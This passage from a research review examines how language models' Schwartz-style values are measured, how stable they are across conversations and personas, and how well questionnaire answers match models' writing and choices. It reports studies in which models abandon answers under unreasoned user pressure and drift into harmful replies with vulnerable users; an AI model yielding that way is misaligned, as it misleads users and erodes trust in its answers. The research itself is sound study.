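All these studies assume that Schwartz's categories suit language models. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to build categories from what models write. It adapts a method from personality psychology. The method assumes that a language has words for all the important differences between people, so researchers collect those words and see which qualities occur together.

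Ye and colleagues used language models to identify the values expressed in a large collection of model-written text, and reduced them to 123, such as autonomy, teamwork and logic. They then asked 33 models for advice in 123 questions, each designed to bring out one of these values. Every model answered under 21 prompts, and each pairing of a model with a prompt counted as a "subject", for a total of 693. Another language model scored how far the answers supported or opposed each value. The researchers then analyzed the correlations between the scores statistically and found five factors.

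| Factor | Values with a high weight | Most closely related Schwartz values |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence (0.65) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security (−0.78), conformity (−0.72), self-direction (0.60) |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security (0.62) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement (0.66) |
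| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism (0.47) |

The numbers in the last column are correlations. Several are strong, although Ye and colleagues call the overlap with Schwartz's values weak to moderate. Risk-taking and rule-following, which correlated at −0.55 with each other, look much like Schwartz's opposition between openness to change and conservation. Social responsibility is close to self-transcendence. The five factors also formed a circle, with compatible ones near each other.

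Rationality is the main exception, since its correlation with every Schwartz value was below 0.5. It may be something that Schwartz's list misses in models. But the values it covers, including neutrality, seem to describe how a good assistant answers questions. Researchers would need to score people's advice in the same way to tell whether rationality is specific to models.

Ye and colleagues tested whether their five factors describe the data better than Schwartz's categories do. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90, the five factors scored 0.68, Schwartz's four higher-order groups 0.56 and his ten basic values 0.23. On another standard measure of fit, the five factors did slightly worse than both of Schwartz's systems. None of the three fits well. The test also favoured the five factors, because the researchers had already removed values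 that did not clearly belong to one of them. For Schwartz's systems, they assigned each remaining value to the category closest in meaning, even though a value such as objectivity has no obvious place there.

The five factors predicted which of two models would do better on a safety benchmark with 87% accuracy, compared with 81% for the four higher-order groups and 74% for the ten values, though the results varied widely between trials. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality predicted safer models, while risk-taking and self-competence predicted less safe ones. A developer who wants to predict safety might reasonably prefer the five factors.

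They cast less doubt on Schwartz's broad dimensions, most of which reappeared in an analysis that did not start from his list of values. The ten individual values look more doubtful, although statistical models also have trouble separating all ten in people.

The most serious weakness is in the 21 prompts. One was an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the other 20 were Rozen and colleagues' value anchors, which are based on Schwartz's theory. About 95% of the subjects were therefore models playing a person with an assigned value. Ye and colleagues argue that steering a model towards one value does not bias the correlations between values, but Rozen and colleagues found that value anchors changed those correlations a great deal and made them more human-like.

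The 33 sets of answers under the ordinary prompt could provide a better test, because they come from different models that nobody had told what to value. If the models that gave more weight to risk in their advice also gave less to rules and security, that would be evidence of a value structure that did not come from a prompt. However, 33 is a small sample for a statistical analysis.

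## Do a model's values stay the same across conversations?

A language model's answers to a values questionnaire might change with the conversation that came before, because that conversation is part of the text from which the model computes its answers. Most people would answer much the same way after a chat about chess as after hearing a joke. Researchers have tested whether models' answers change by giving them the Portrait Values Questionnaire after unrelated conversations and in assigned roles. They have also tested whether a model keeps its position when a user argues with it.

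### Three kinds of stability

A respondent is consistent on repetition if they give the same answer when asked the same question again in the same setting. Psychologists use two other measures to compare answers from different occasions. Ipsative stability is the degree to which one respondent's values keep their order, for example with benevolence always above power. Rank-order stability is the degree to which a group of respondents keep their order on one value, for example with a nurse always scoring higher on benevolence than a banker. Researchers calculate both as correlations, where 1 means perfect stability.

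Suppose a model plays three characters, and each fills in the questionnaire after a conversation about chess and again after one about jokes.

| | Benevolence after chess | Power after chess | Benevolence after jokes | Power after jokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Priest | 5.2 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| Banker | 5.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

All three characters put benevolence above power both times, so ipsative stability is perfect. But the nurse is the most benevolent character after the chess conversation and the least benevolent after the jokes. The order of the characters reverses on both values, so rank-order stability is as low as it can be. The model might still be perfectly consistent on repetition, giving the same ratings every time the experimenter repeats the chess conversation.

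Rank-order stability can also hold when ipsative stability fails. If the jokes had lowered every character's benevolence score by three points and raised their power score by one, the nurse would still be the most benevolent, but all three characters would rank power first.

### After a chat about chess

Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave the questionnaire to a GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and varied parts of the context unrelated to values. They changed the topic of a preceding conversation, the format of the question (such as a chat message or computer code), and an opening Wikipedia paragraph about a type of music. The topics and formats significantly changed the scores on all ten values, and the music paragraphs changed all but power. Asking the questions in C++ code instead of a chat lowered benevolence, universalism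 and self-direction. These shifts were larger than the variation from shuffling the answer options, but a significant shift can still be too small to change the order of the values.

*Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) measured the order directly in 21 models from six families. Each model discussed grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with a second copy of itself, which played a human user. After three messages, the model rated one portrait from the 40-item questionnaire. The researchers asked about each portrait separately after the same conversation, so no answer could influence another. They tested the models without a persona, as 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's Middle-earth, and as 50 real people. The table compares three of the steadier models with people other researchers had followed for years.

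| Respondents | Rank-order stability (models playing Tolkien characters) | Ipsative stability (models without a persona) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families had more stable values than Llama 2 and Phi. Versions trained to follow instructions or to chat always had higher ipsative stability than their base models. Size alone did not guarantee stability, since the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 scored only 0.17.

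The comparison with people favours the models, because two or eight years of growing up should change someone's values more than a few messages about chess, so Mixtral's 0.84 doesn't show that its values are as stable as a person's. The low rank-order figures are more informative. No model playing fictional characters matched either human group, even though a character like Gandalf has a much more settled personality than a ten-year-old. When the models played the real people, the best results were only 0.50 for Mixtral and 0.46 for Qwen-72B.

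Mixtral's rank-order stability fell further in longer conversations, from 0.42 after three messages to 0.15 after 43, but its ipsative stability in the same roles stayed high. A further analysis by Kovač and colleagues confirmed that the characters were becoming more alike. They suspect that training models to be assistants pulls every role towards a similar profile.

This matters to anyone who uses personas to simulate a population, because a researcher might find that one simulated group values tradition more than another and get the opposite result after a different opening conversation. The characters' choices were also unstable. The best model's rank-order stability was 0.31 when the characters decided how many coins to give a beggar and 0.16 when they decided whether to return a lost bag. It was much higher, at 0.68, when they planned how much time to spend on religious practice.

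All 21 models date from January 2024 or earlier, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current ones. But newer models have trouble with personas too. For *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) built 1,200 personas from answers to the World Values Survey and had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B play them in about 4,000 conversations. More than half the personas did not express their assigned values at the start, and only 2% to 7% drifted away from them later. The study placed values on two broad cultural dimensions instead of Schwartz's circle.

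Low rank-order stability can therefore arise without much drift. If a model plays 60 characters in almost the same way, small random changes in its answers are enough to change the characters' rank order.

### Steady on one task, unsteady on another

*Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with seven to nine billion parameters. The questions came from the 40-item questionnaire and from 1,613 scenarios that offer a choice between two actions, each serving a different value. Each model did three kinds of task. In the repetition task, it answered every question ten times. In the interaction task, a second copy of the model argued against its answer for up to nine rounds. In the open-ended task, it wrote about each question ten times in its own words.

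| Model | Questionnaire ratings that changed in ten repeats | Scenario choices that changed in ten repeats | Portraits with a consistent stance in free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% | 57.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% | 23% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 27% | 38% |

GLM4-9B changed its rating of every portrait at least once but never changed its choice in a scenario. A single different answer in ten counts as a change, so a model that gives its usual rating 80% of the time has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of showing no change. Du and colleagues suspect that part of the difference arises because the questionnaire offers six answers and the scenarios only two.

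Mistral-7B gave the same questionnaire ratings whenever the prompt stayed the same. After small changes to the prompt, such as a paraphrase, a spelling mistake or reordered options, only about 21% of its ratings stayed the same, compared with about 17% expected from choosing at random among six options. Its perfect consistency on identical prompts therefore showed only that the program returned the same output for the same input.

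The interaction task again gave different results. Llama-3-8B was the only model that mostly resisted persuasion on the questionnaire, but it changed its choice in 91.9% of the scenarios after one round. Mistral-7B was persuaded on the questionnaire but resisted most in the scenarios. A developer who ran only one of these tests could judge either model more stable, depending on which test they chose.

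Each model also rated its confidence in its answers from 0 to 1. The correlation between confidence and how consistently the model answered when asked again ranged from −0.36 to 0.30, depending on the model and the task. So a user can't rely on these models' stated confidence to tell which answers would change on a second attempt. Most models also reported more confidence as the arguments went on. The study covers only small models, and larger ones may judge their own consistency better.

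### Turning each value up and down

Unrelated conversations change a model's values by accident, but researchers can also change them deliberately with a persona prompt. In *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz’s Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, Hyland, Newsham and Prince tested how well such prompts work for each of the ten basic values. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one persona that embraced each value and one that rejected it, each described by three words such as "freedom" or "creativity". The model completed the 57-item PVQ-RR 300 times as each persona and 300 times as "a neutral individual".

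Every persona moved its target value in the intended direction. Among the personas that embraced a value, the effect was largest for tradition, with a t statistic of 155, and smallest for the tolerance part of universalism, with 20. With 300 runs in each group, these correspond to differences of about 13 and 1.6 standard deviations. These differences can't be compared with differences between people, because the standard deviations measure variation across repeated answers to a single prompt. Tolerance had little room to rise, since GPT-4o-mini had rated it close to the maximum in an earlier test without a value persona.

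As the targeted value changed, the other values changed roughly as the value circle predicts, as they had with Rozen and colleagues' value anchors. The personas generally worked, but security was an exception. The persona that rejected security still gave personal security more weight than the human median, and the persona that embraced it gave the security of society less weight than the human median.

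Even without a persona, replacing the gender-neutral wording of the items with feminine wording significantly changed the scores for eight of the 19 values. Hyland and colleagues describe the profiles they produced as simulations under particular prompts, not as evidence of stable motives inside the model.

### Does easy steering mean that a model has no values?

One interpretation is that a model has no values of its own, only a range of viewpoints that different prompts bring out. Kovač's team drew this conclusion in 2023, when they called a model a "superposition of perspectives". *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) explains a similar idea with the game of 20 questions. A human player chooses an object before the guessing starts, but a chatbot doesn't, so every object that fits its answers so far remains possible. The chatbot may keep a range of possible characters open in the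 same way.

The alternative is that a model is like an actor, whose own values don't change with the role. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, we can ask about the Assistant's values even if the underlying network has none, just as readers can discuss Hamlet's values without attributing them to Shakespeare. They leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything the system does.

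Both interpretations predict that a persona prompt will work, so the GPT-4o-mini results can't be used to tell which is right, though their predictions differ in other cases.

| Test | If there is no default | If there is a default beneath the role |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation before the questionnaire | The order of values changes | The order mostly survives |
| Long conversation in a role | Different roles drift in different directions | All roles drift towards the same profile |
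| Prompt and user pull towards opposing values | The stronger or more recent influence wins | The side closer to the default usually wins |
| Random personas | Every value follows the persona | Some values hardly move |

The 2024 results suggest that at least the better models have a default set of values. Mixtral and Qwen-72B ranked values in mostly the same order across topics, and the Tolkien characters Mixtral played converged on similar values.

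In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) ran a test of the third kind on three open models, Qwen3-14B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. In ten-turn conversations, they steered the model towards one value while another model, playing the user, pushed for the same value or its opposite. One set of scenarios opposed universalism to power, and the other opposed self-direction to security. They tracked the model's values with a linear probe, a simple statistical tool that estimates them from the numbers the model computes internally.

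Without steering, the models leaned towards universalism and self-direction, but they generally followed a user who pushed the other way. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, whichever of the two matched the model's original leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. In one set of conversations, both the instructions and the user pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards power. The model moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed, and by turn 7 it favoured universalism.

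This is the best evidence that a model can return to its default values, but it has weaknesses. The unsteered conversations also contained a simulated user, so the measured leaning comes partly from the pairing of model and user. For two of the three models, the leaning towards universalism was small compared with the variation between scenarios. The probe is only moderately accurate, and nobody checked its readings of these conversations against human judgements.

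The average over a conversation can also hide a sharp drop. Qwen3-14B, instructed to favour self-direction while talking to a user who favoured security, began with a lead of 2.10 standard deviations for self-direction. By the second turn the lead had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.4, where it stayed. Liscio and colleagues still count this as a win for self-direction. They also tried altering the model's internal numbers instead of its instructions, which maintained the intended preference better but often made the model repeat itself in loops.

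*VALUEFLOW* (2026) found a similar fading over 100 turns. A prompt in the first turn told Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B to strongly favour or oppose benevolence, and its effect weakened as they answered more questions. The models may have been returning to their default values, or the instruction may have had less influence as text accumulated. Comparing their final answers with those of a model that never received the instruction would help to separate these explanations.

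### Random personas and the model's interior

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) tested seven models with 200 random personas that varied in age, religion, occupation, country and other details. The models completed the PVQ-RR and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which covers concerns such as harm, fairness, authority and purity. Across personas, about 60% of the answers to a typical item were the same option. On harm and fairness, around 90% of answers fell on two neighbouring options, compared with 62% to 68% for group loyalty, authority and purity.

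The researchers attribute this to an "inertia" in the models. Their most striking figure, a correlation above 0.99 between three separate sets of 200 personas, is weak evidence for that, because even a perfect simulator with no leanings would give nearly the same averages for three large random samples of people. Real people might also mostly agree that it is wrong to hurt a defenceless animal, and the study didn't put the same questions to people with the personas' characteristics. The order of the items also affected the results. In one comparison, the margin by which harm exceeded the average rating fell from 0.60 to 0.14 when the researchers shuffled the items.

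Some values did change with the persona. In the three models where the researchers could analyse this, average tradition scores ranged from 2.48 for non-religious personas to 4.32 for Orthodox Christians, while universalism hardly varied with religion. But GPT-4o-mini gave universalism a much lower score when its persona rejected that value. A model may keep its usual answer when a prompt only mentions someone's job and religion, but change it when the prompt names the value.

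In Atif's study, many moderate personas moved towards tradition and survival values. This is harder to reconcile with a single default, because falling back on the liberal profile that researchers often find in chatbots should have moved the simulated population towards secular and self-expressive values. The models may have exaggerated the personas' backgrounds, or a model's default may depend on the setting.

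Evidence from models' internal activity supports the comparison with an actor. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity in three open models as they played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The activity varied most along a dimension running from fantastical characters to assistant-like roles, and the models' default activity was almost at the assistant end. Ordinary requests, such as coding questions, kept them there. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, tended to move them away, sometimes with harmful results. The researchers conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. They did not measure Schwartz's values, so the study does not show whether movement along this dimension goes with a change in a model's value priorities.

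In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) found that prompting models to be agreeable made them rate themselves as much more agreeable, but had almost no effect on how often they changed their answer to a moral dilemma to match a user's opinion. The study measured personality traits rather than values, but it raises the possibility that a persona prompt changes questionnaire scores much more than it changes behavior.

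Given these experiments, models trained as assistants probably have default values, but the defaults are weak. A single user who consistently favours security can move a model away from self-direction. A model firmly committed to self-direction should resist this unless the user has given it a good reason to change.

### Pressure from users

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Nine models answered two-option factual and moral questions, then answered them again with a note that experts or a majority favoured the other answer, without any reasons. On factual questions, the strongest notes changed 40% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. On moral questions, they changed 37% of each, which the researchers call "direction-blind" compliance.

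That conclusion is doubtful because the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark, labeling them right or wrong splits them almost at random, and pressure should change both groups equally. The study does show how much models differ in yielding to pressure. On moral questions, strong notes changed about 10% of Llama 3.1 70B's matching answers and 68% of GPT-4o-mini's.

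When a model changes its answer after a user objects, the objection isn't always the cause. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compared users who disagreed with users who made a neutral remark, such as saying they had been looking at the question again that evening. Even after the neutral remark, an early training version of OLMo-3 7B had an average probability of 0.46 of abandoning the verdict it had been given. A finished chatbot should be steadier, but studies of how it responds to user pressure still need neutral remarks as a control.

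*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar baseline for judgments about everyday conflicts between people. Models gave a different verdict in 4% to 13% of cases when given the same story again. Superficial edits to the story changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within that range, so the edits may have had little effect. Telling the story from another point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts. People might change their verdicts too, since a narrator's viewpoint can affect whom a reader sympathises with.

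*GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found that models' expressed values shifted more with whether they advised someone or acted for themselves than with language, theme or temperature. Three models moved by no more than 0.12 on either of the test's two scales, while three others moved by at least 0.35 on both. The models with the most extreme scores kept their places in the ranking, but those in the middle often changed places, so testing a model as an adviser may not predict how its values compare with other models' when it acts.

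## Do a model's reported values match its choices and its writing?

In a values questionnaire, a language model describes itself, but people mostly use models to get advice, produce text and carry out tasks. If a model reports that it values benevolence most, its advice and decisions should show some sign of this, although a perfect match is too much to expect because people's values also predict their behaviour only modestly. Researchers have looked for such signs by scoring the values in models' writing, making models choose between actions, and giving them tasks to do with software tools.

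### Scoring the values in a text

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-step method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), which infers values from whatever a person or a model has written.

1. A language model splits the text into short statements, each expressing one attitude of the writer.
2. ValueLlama, a small model that the researchers trained for this purpose, judges whether each statement is relevant to each value and whether it supports or opposes that value.
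3. The program averages the results for each value.

In one of the researchers' examples, a schoolchild writes in a diary about finding some money and handing it to a police officer. The first step turns this into a statement about acting generously. For each value that ValueLlama considers relevant, with a probability above 0.5, the score is

score = P(supports) − P(opposes)

If ValueLlama gives a 95% probability that the statement is relevant to benevolence, a 90% probability that it supports benevolence and a 2% probability that it opposes it, the statement scores 0.88 on benevolence. If power has only a 20% probability of being relevant, it gets no score. If the child later writes about refusing to help a classmate and that statement scores −0.40 on benevolence, the child's average is 0.24. An older method, which counts words from a dictionary, would score the child as valuing power because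 the diary contains the word "money".

ValueLlama correctly classified relevance for 90% of 200 test statements and direction for 91.5%. But GPV measures how favourably a writer mentions a value, not how much it matters to them. One approving mention of power can score higher than daily writing about justice that includes a few reservations. In 791 blogs, men scored higher on power (0.63) than on universalism (0.59), although people usually rank power last in questionnaires. GPV's scores also correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with the dictionary method's scores for the same higher-order values.

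Ye and colleagues then compared GPV with questionnaires on 17 language models. In the questionnaires, nearly all of Schwartz's values correlated positively across models, even values that should conflict, because some models rate everything highly. Centring the scores did not produce the value circle. GPV's correlations came much closer to it, but Ye and colleagues suggest this may be because ValueLlama, which does the scoring, has learned which values go together. Some of the circular structure would then come from ValueLlama rather than from the models being scored.

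GPV also predicted which models would score as safer on a benchmark more accurately than the questionnaires did (86% compared with 57%). This comparison favours GPV, because it scored the models' answers to 100 prompts from the same benchmark's data. Those answers can contain unsafe behaviour, such as explaining how to commit a crime, whereas the questionnaires rely on the models' descriptions of themselves.

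Jing Yao and colleagues published two other scoring tools in 2024. FULCRA predicts a score for each of Schwartz's ten values from a complete answer, using labels that people and a GPT model produced together. CLAVE evaluates the values in a model's answer without needing a reference answer.

### Replies that appeal to people with particular values

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses people's agreement with a text to link it to values, whereas scoring programs are used to detect the values it seems to express. The researchers collected 104 real questions from chats with language models, a Reddit forum about personal conflicts and the American advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question. Then 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thoughts, with about 46 people rating each reply, and completed the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.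 If people who care a lot about security tend to recognise their own thoughts in a reply, that reply becomes an item for security, whatever words it uses.

The results suggest that the value a text seems to express is a poor predictor of whom it appeals to. For example, a reply that recommends taking charge may seem to express power without appealing especially to people who want power. When GPT-4o wrote replies intended to express a particular value, only about 11% of them appealed to people who held that value. By the same standard, only 10% of a sample of texts from FULCRA's dataset matched their original labels.

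These links between replies and values are noisy. Han and colleagues tested 520 replies against ten values, for a total of 5,200 correlations, and kept the 549 that were statistically significant and stronger than 0.3 in either direction. With 46 raters per reply, about 4% of unrelated pairs, or roughly 220, would also pass by chance, so up to two in five of the links could be false. Real but weaker links would often fail, which helps explain why so few of the earlier labels held up.

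The researchers had 44 models rate the replies in the same way and centred the scores. Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction and low on power, achievement and tradition. Universalism, which usually ranks near the top when models complete Schwartz's questionnaires, was close to neutral. Replacing abstract portraits with realistic advice therefore changed the profile, even though the models were still rating how well the text matched their own thoughts.

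Most of the same team later replaced these ratings with a measure closer to writing. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely eight open models were to write each Value Portrait reply by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, so the models did not have to describe themselves. They then averaged the results for the replies linked to each value and compared the resulting ranking of values with the models' questionnaire answers.

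| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 40-item and 21-item questionnaires | 0.74 |
| 40-item questionnaire and probability of writing the replies | 0.31 |
| 21-item questionnaire and probability of writing the replies | 0.28 |

The two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with what the models were likely to write. Correlations between the 40-item version and the models' likely writing ranged from −0.08 to 0.72. With only ten values to rank, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be clearly different from zero, and only Qwen 2.5 72B's did.

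Adding up logarithms favours short replies, since every extra token lowers the total. Song and colleagues corrected for length, and the gap remained. A more serious problem is that some of the links between replies and values may be flukes, which would lower the correlations even for a perfectly consistent model. The team also tested the replies on people whose answers had not been used to establish the links, and these participants gave higher ratings to replies that matched their questionnaire profiles. This shows that some correspondence is possible, but it doesn't provide a human figure to compare with 0.31.

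Power ranked higher in the replies than in the 40-item questionnaire for all eight models. This could mean that models rate power as unimportant when asked about it but readily write advice that appeals to people who value power. However, models usually rank power last in questionnaires, and from last place its rank in the replies could only be the same or higher.

When Song and colleagues gave the models a demographic persona, the models' questionnaire answers changed in ways that resembled real differences between people, but the probabilities the models assigned to replies did not. A researcher who checked a simulated population only with a questionnaire could conclude that the personas worked and be wrong about how the simulated people would write.

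### Choosing the action that fits the value

Kasat and colleagues found that some models gave high-minded reasons that did not seem to fit their choices. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, looked for a similar mismatch using Schwartz's values. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work, religion and health, to make 132 settings. For each setting and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's survey, they generated one action that expressed the value and one that rejected it, for a total of 14,784 actions. Seven models first stated whether they agreed with each value and then, in a separate task, chose between the two actions. Both tasks used eight prompt wordings.

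In one case, on health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected "social power" but then chose to decide which healthcare provider the family would visit and to make sure everyone followed the recommendation. In another, on work in India, a model rejected social power but chose to delegate tasks and set deadlines for a team. The second case may not be a contradiction, because a manager can set deadlines without wanting to dominate anyone.

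Shen and colleagues report "alignment rates" between 0.18 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These are F1 scores that measure only how well the rejections in one task match those in the other. Because the models accepted most of the values, the scores can be low even when the two tasks usually produce the same answer. Across all cases, the two answers disagreed 14% to 19% of the time.

A simple count can also mislead, because a model that accepts nearly everything will give matching answers most of the time. Readers can use the published figures to estimate how often the two answers would differ if they were unrelated.

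| Model | Observed mismatches | Mismatches expected from unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | about 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19% | about 22% |

GPT-4o-mini's stated values therefore helped predict its choices, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's hardly did. Almost all GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches went in one direction. It rejected about a fifth of the values when asked directly, but chose the action that went against the value only about 3% of the time. It may simply have picked whichever action sounded more positive.

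The match also varied by country. GPT-4o-mini's F1 score was 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, and Llama 3.3 70B's was 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. A model's values could be less consistent in these settings, or the actions that a language model wrote for Uganda could express the intended values less faithfully. People from the relevant cultures checked 90 of the actions, which is too few to rule out the second explanation for each country.

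Huang and colleagues tested ten models, including closed ones such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the models choose between four different values instead of for or against one. They took 3,000 situations from Reddit and had GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 write an action for each of Schwartz's ten basic values. In one situation, a separated mother is upset that her son's father is taking the three-year-old to a party at his new girlfriend's house without consulting her. She can insist on being consulted about all such plans, propose a meeting to clarify what they agreed, focus on how much her son will enjoy the bouncy castle, or remind the father of the family traditions they agreed to uphold.

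The models' questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.32 with how often they chose each value, compared with 0.41 for the 47 people in the study. This difference means little with only ten values, so the study provides no good evidence that models are less consistent than people. When the researchers named a value, four of the models correctly identified the action that served it 88.7% of the time on average.

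The weak correlation, which Huang and colleagues call a gap between knowing and acting, has a simpler explanation. The ten models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and the average model's choices correlated with the average person's at 0.99, which suggests that some values led to better advice than others. The mother may propose a meeting because it is more likely to solve her problem, even if she cares no more about the value behind that option than about her child's enjoyment. If most respondents choose the most sensible action, their choices will show little about their values, however consistent those values are.

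### The same situations in three formats

A model's answers to a questionnaire and to a set of dilemmas can differ because the two cover different things. *STONIC* reduced this problem by giving models the same 5,144 situations in three formats. The situations came from Value Portrait and three other collections, and covered conflicts over the use of AI, everyday dilemmas and short moral choices. The researchers tested 35 configurations of open-weight models, which others can download and run, including 20 instruction-tuned and 15 base models.

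In the rating format, a model rated one response to a situation at a time on the six-point scale of Schwartz's portrait questionnaires. In the choice format, it picked between two responses, then picked again with their order reversed. In the free format, it wrote a short answer about what should be done and why. Each configuration also completed the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

Models' ratings predicted their choices fairly well. A model scored one point for choosing the response it had rated higher, half a point if the ratings were tied and zero for choosing the one it had rated lower, so random choices would average 0.5. Among the ten configurations that met all the study's standards for reporting a result, the median score was 0.73 and the highest was 0.86, from Qwen3.6 27B.

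Those ten are among 17 configurations that gave enough answers to calculate a result. The other seven also chose the higher-rated response more often than chance in every collection, and the effects were statistically significant. They missed the standard only because too many of their answers were unusable in at least one collection. The remaining 18 configurations, mostly base models, could not follow the answer formats well enough for any estimate. Among models that can do the task, the link between rating and choosing therefore looks dependable, though far from perfect.

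The researchers next used GPV's scoring program to turn the ratings, choices and free answers into value profiles. The table shows how the ten values ranked on average in each format.

| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hedonism | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
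| Stimulation | 6 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Tradition | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Only power ranked about the same on every measure. Conformity ranked ninth in the questionnaire but first in the ratings, and universalism fell from second in the questionnaire to ninth in the free answers. For individual configurations, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. It was only 0.04 between the questionnaire and the free answers, so a model's questionnaire profile barely predicted the values the program found in its writing.

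Part of the higher agreement between ratings and choices comes from the method. Both profiles use the same responses with the same value scores, so if the program wrongly labels a response as conformity, the mistake affects both profiles in the same way. The program has to give each free answer a new score, and errors in these scores lower the correlation.

The ranks for free answers also depend on what the situations are about. Security ranked highest in the free answers to conflicts over AI, while conformity and benevolence ranked highest in those to everyday dilemmas. The program found self-direction in 28% of the free answers, which often opposed it. It found universalism in only 4.5%, but nearly all of those answers supported it. Universalism ranks low because it seldom came up or the program seldom noticed it, not because the models rejected it.

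### Why one profile would mislead

The researchers reject combining these results into a single profile. In one of their examples, GLM-4.7 responded to someone in an unhappy marriage. It gave its highest rating to a response that suggested focusing on personal growth and building a support network. When it chose between pairs of responses, a different one won every comparison, whichever order the pair was shown in. When it wrote its own advice, it recommended consulting a divorce attorney, making a plan and gathering resources to regain control. Averaging the three results would suggest that the model values a little of everything, and would hide the fact that its answer changed with the task.

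They also required the program to find values in at least 80% of the answers in every collection before they would conclude that two formats express the same values. It found none in 47% of the free answers, so no configuration qualified. This leaves open whether models have a common profile across formats. The direct estimates were slightly positive. In all 18 configurations where the comparison was possible, a model's free answer was more similar to the responses it had rated highly in the same situation than to those from other situations, but the median difference in similarity was only 0.07.

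The most consistent result came from another test, in which the models chose between their own earlier free answers and responses the researchers supplied. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and scored it +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the supplied response both times, and 0 if its choice changed. All 17 eligible configurations preferred their own answers, with a median score of 0.79.

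This looks like a commitment that holds in both writing and choosing, but it could have other causes. A model's own answer includes a reason, while many of the supplied responses only state an action, so the model may prefer the more detailed text. It may also prefer its own style. Adding free-form answers from other models would help to separate these explanations. If a model still preferred its own answer to an equally detailed one that recommended something else, that would be better evidence that its choice was based on the recommendation.

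The order of the options affected the models' choices in all 18 configurations where the researchers could test it properly. Ten favoured the first option and eight the second. Ministral 8B picked the first option about 66% of the time, and Llama 3 8B about 39%.

### How the scoring program changes the result

Any profile drawn from free text depends on the program that scores it. *STONIC* applied five scoring methods to the same free answers. Two of them used GPV's first step to split each answer into statements, and differed only in how they labelled the statements. Universalism ranked ninth of the ten values when ValueLlama did the labelling, but first when a classifier based on the DeBERTa model did.

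The programs differ partly because they measure different things. ValueLlama distinguishes supporting a value from opposing it, whereas the DeBERTa classifier detects only whether the value is present. An answer that warns against letting one person take control mentions power but opposes it, so the two programs should label it differently. But they also make mistakes. The researchers found that ValueLlama detected no values in some answers that showed obvious concern for the environment, which is part of universalism.

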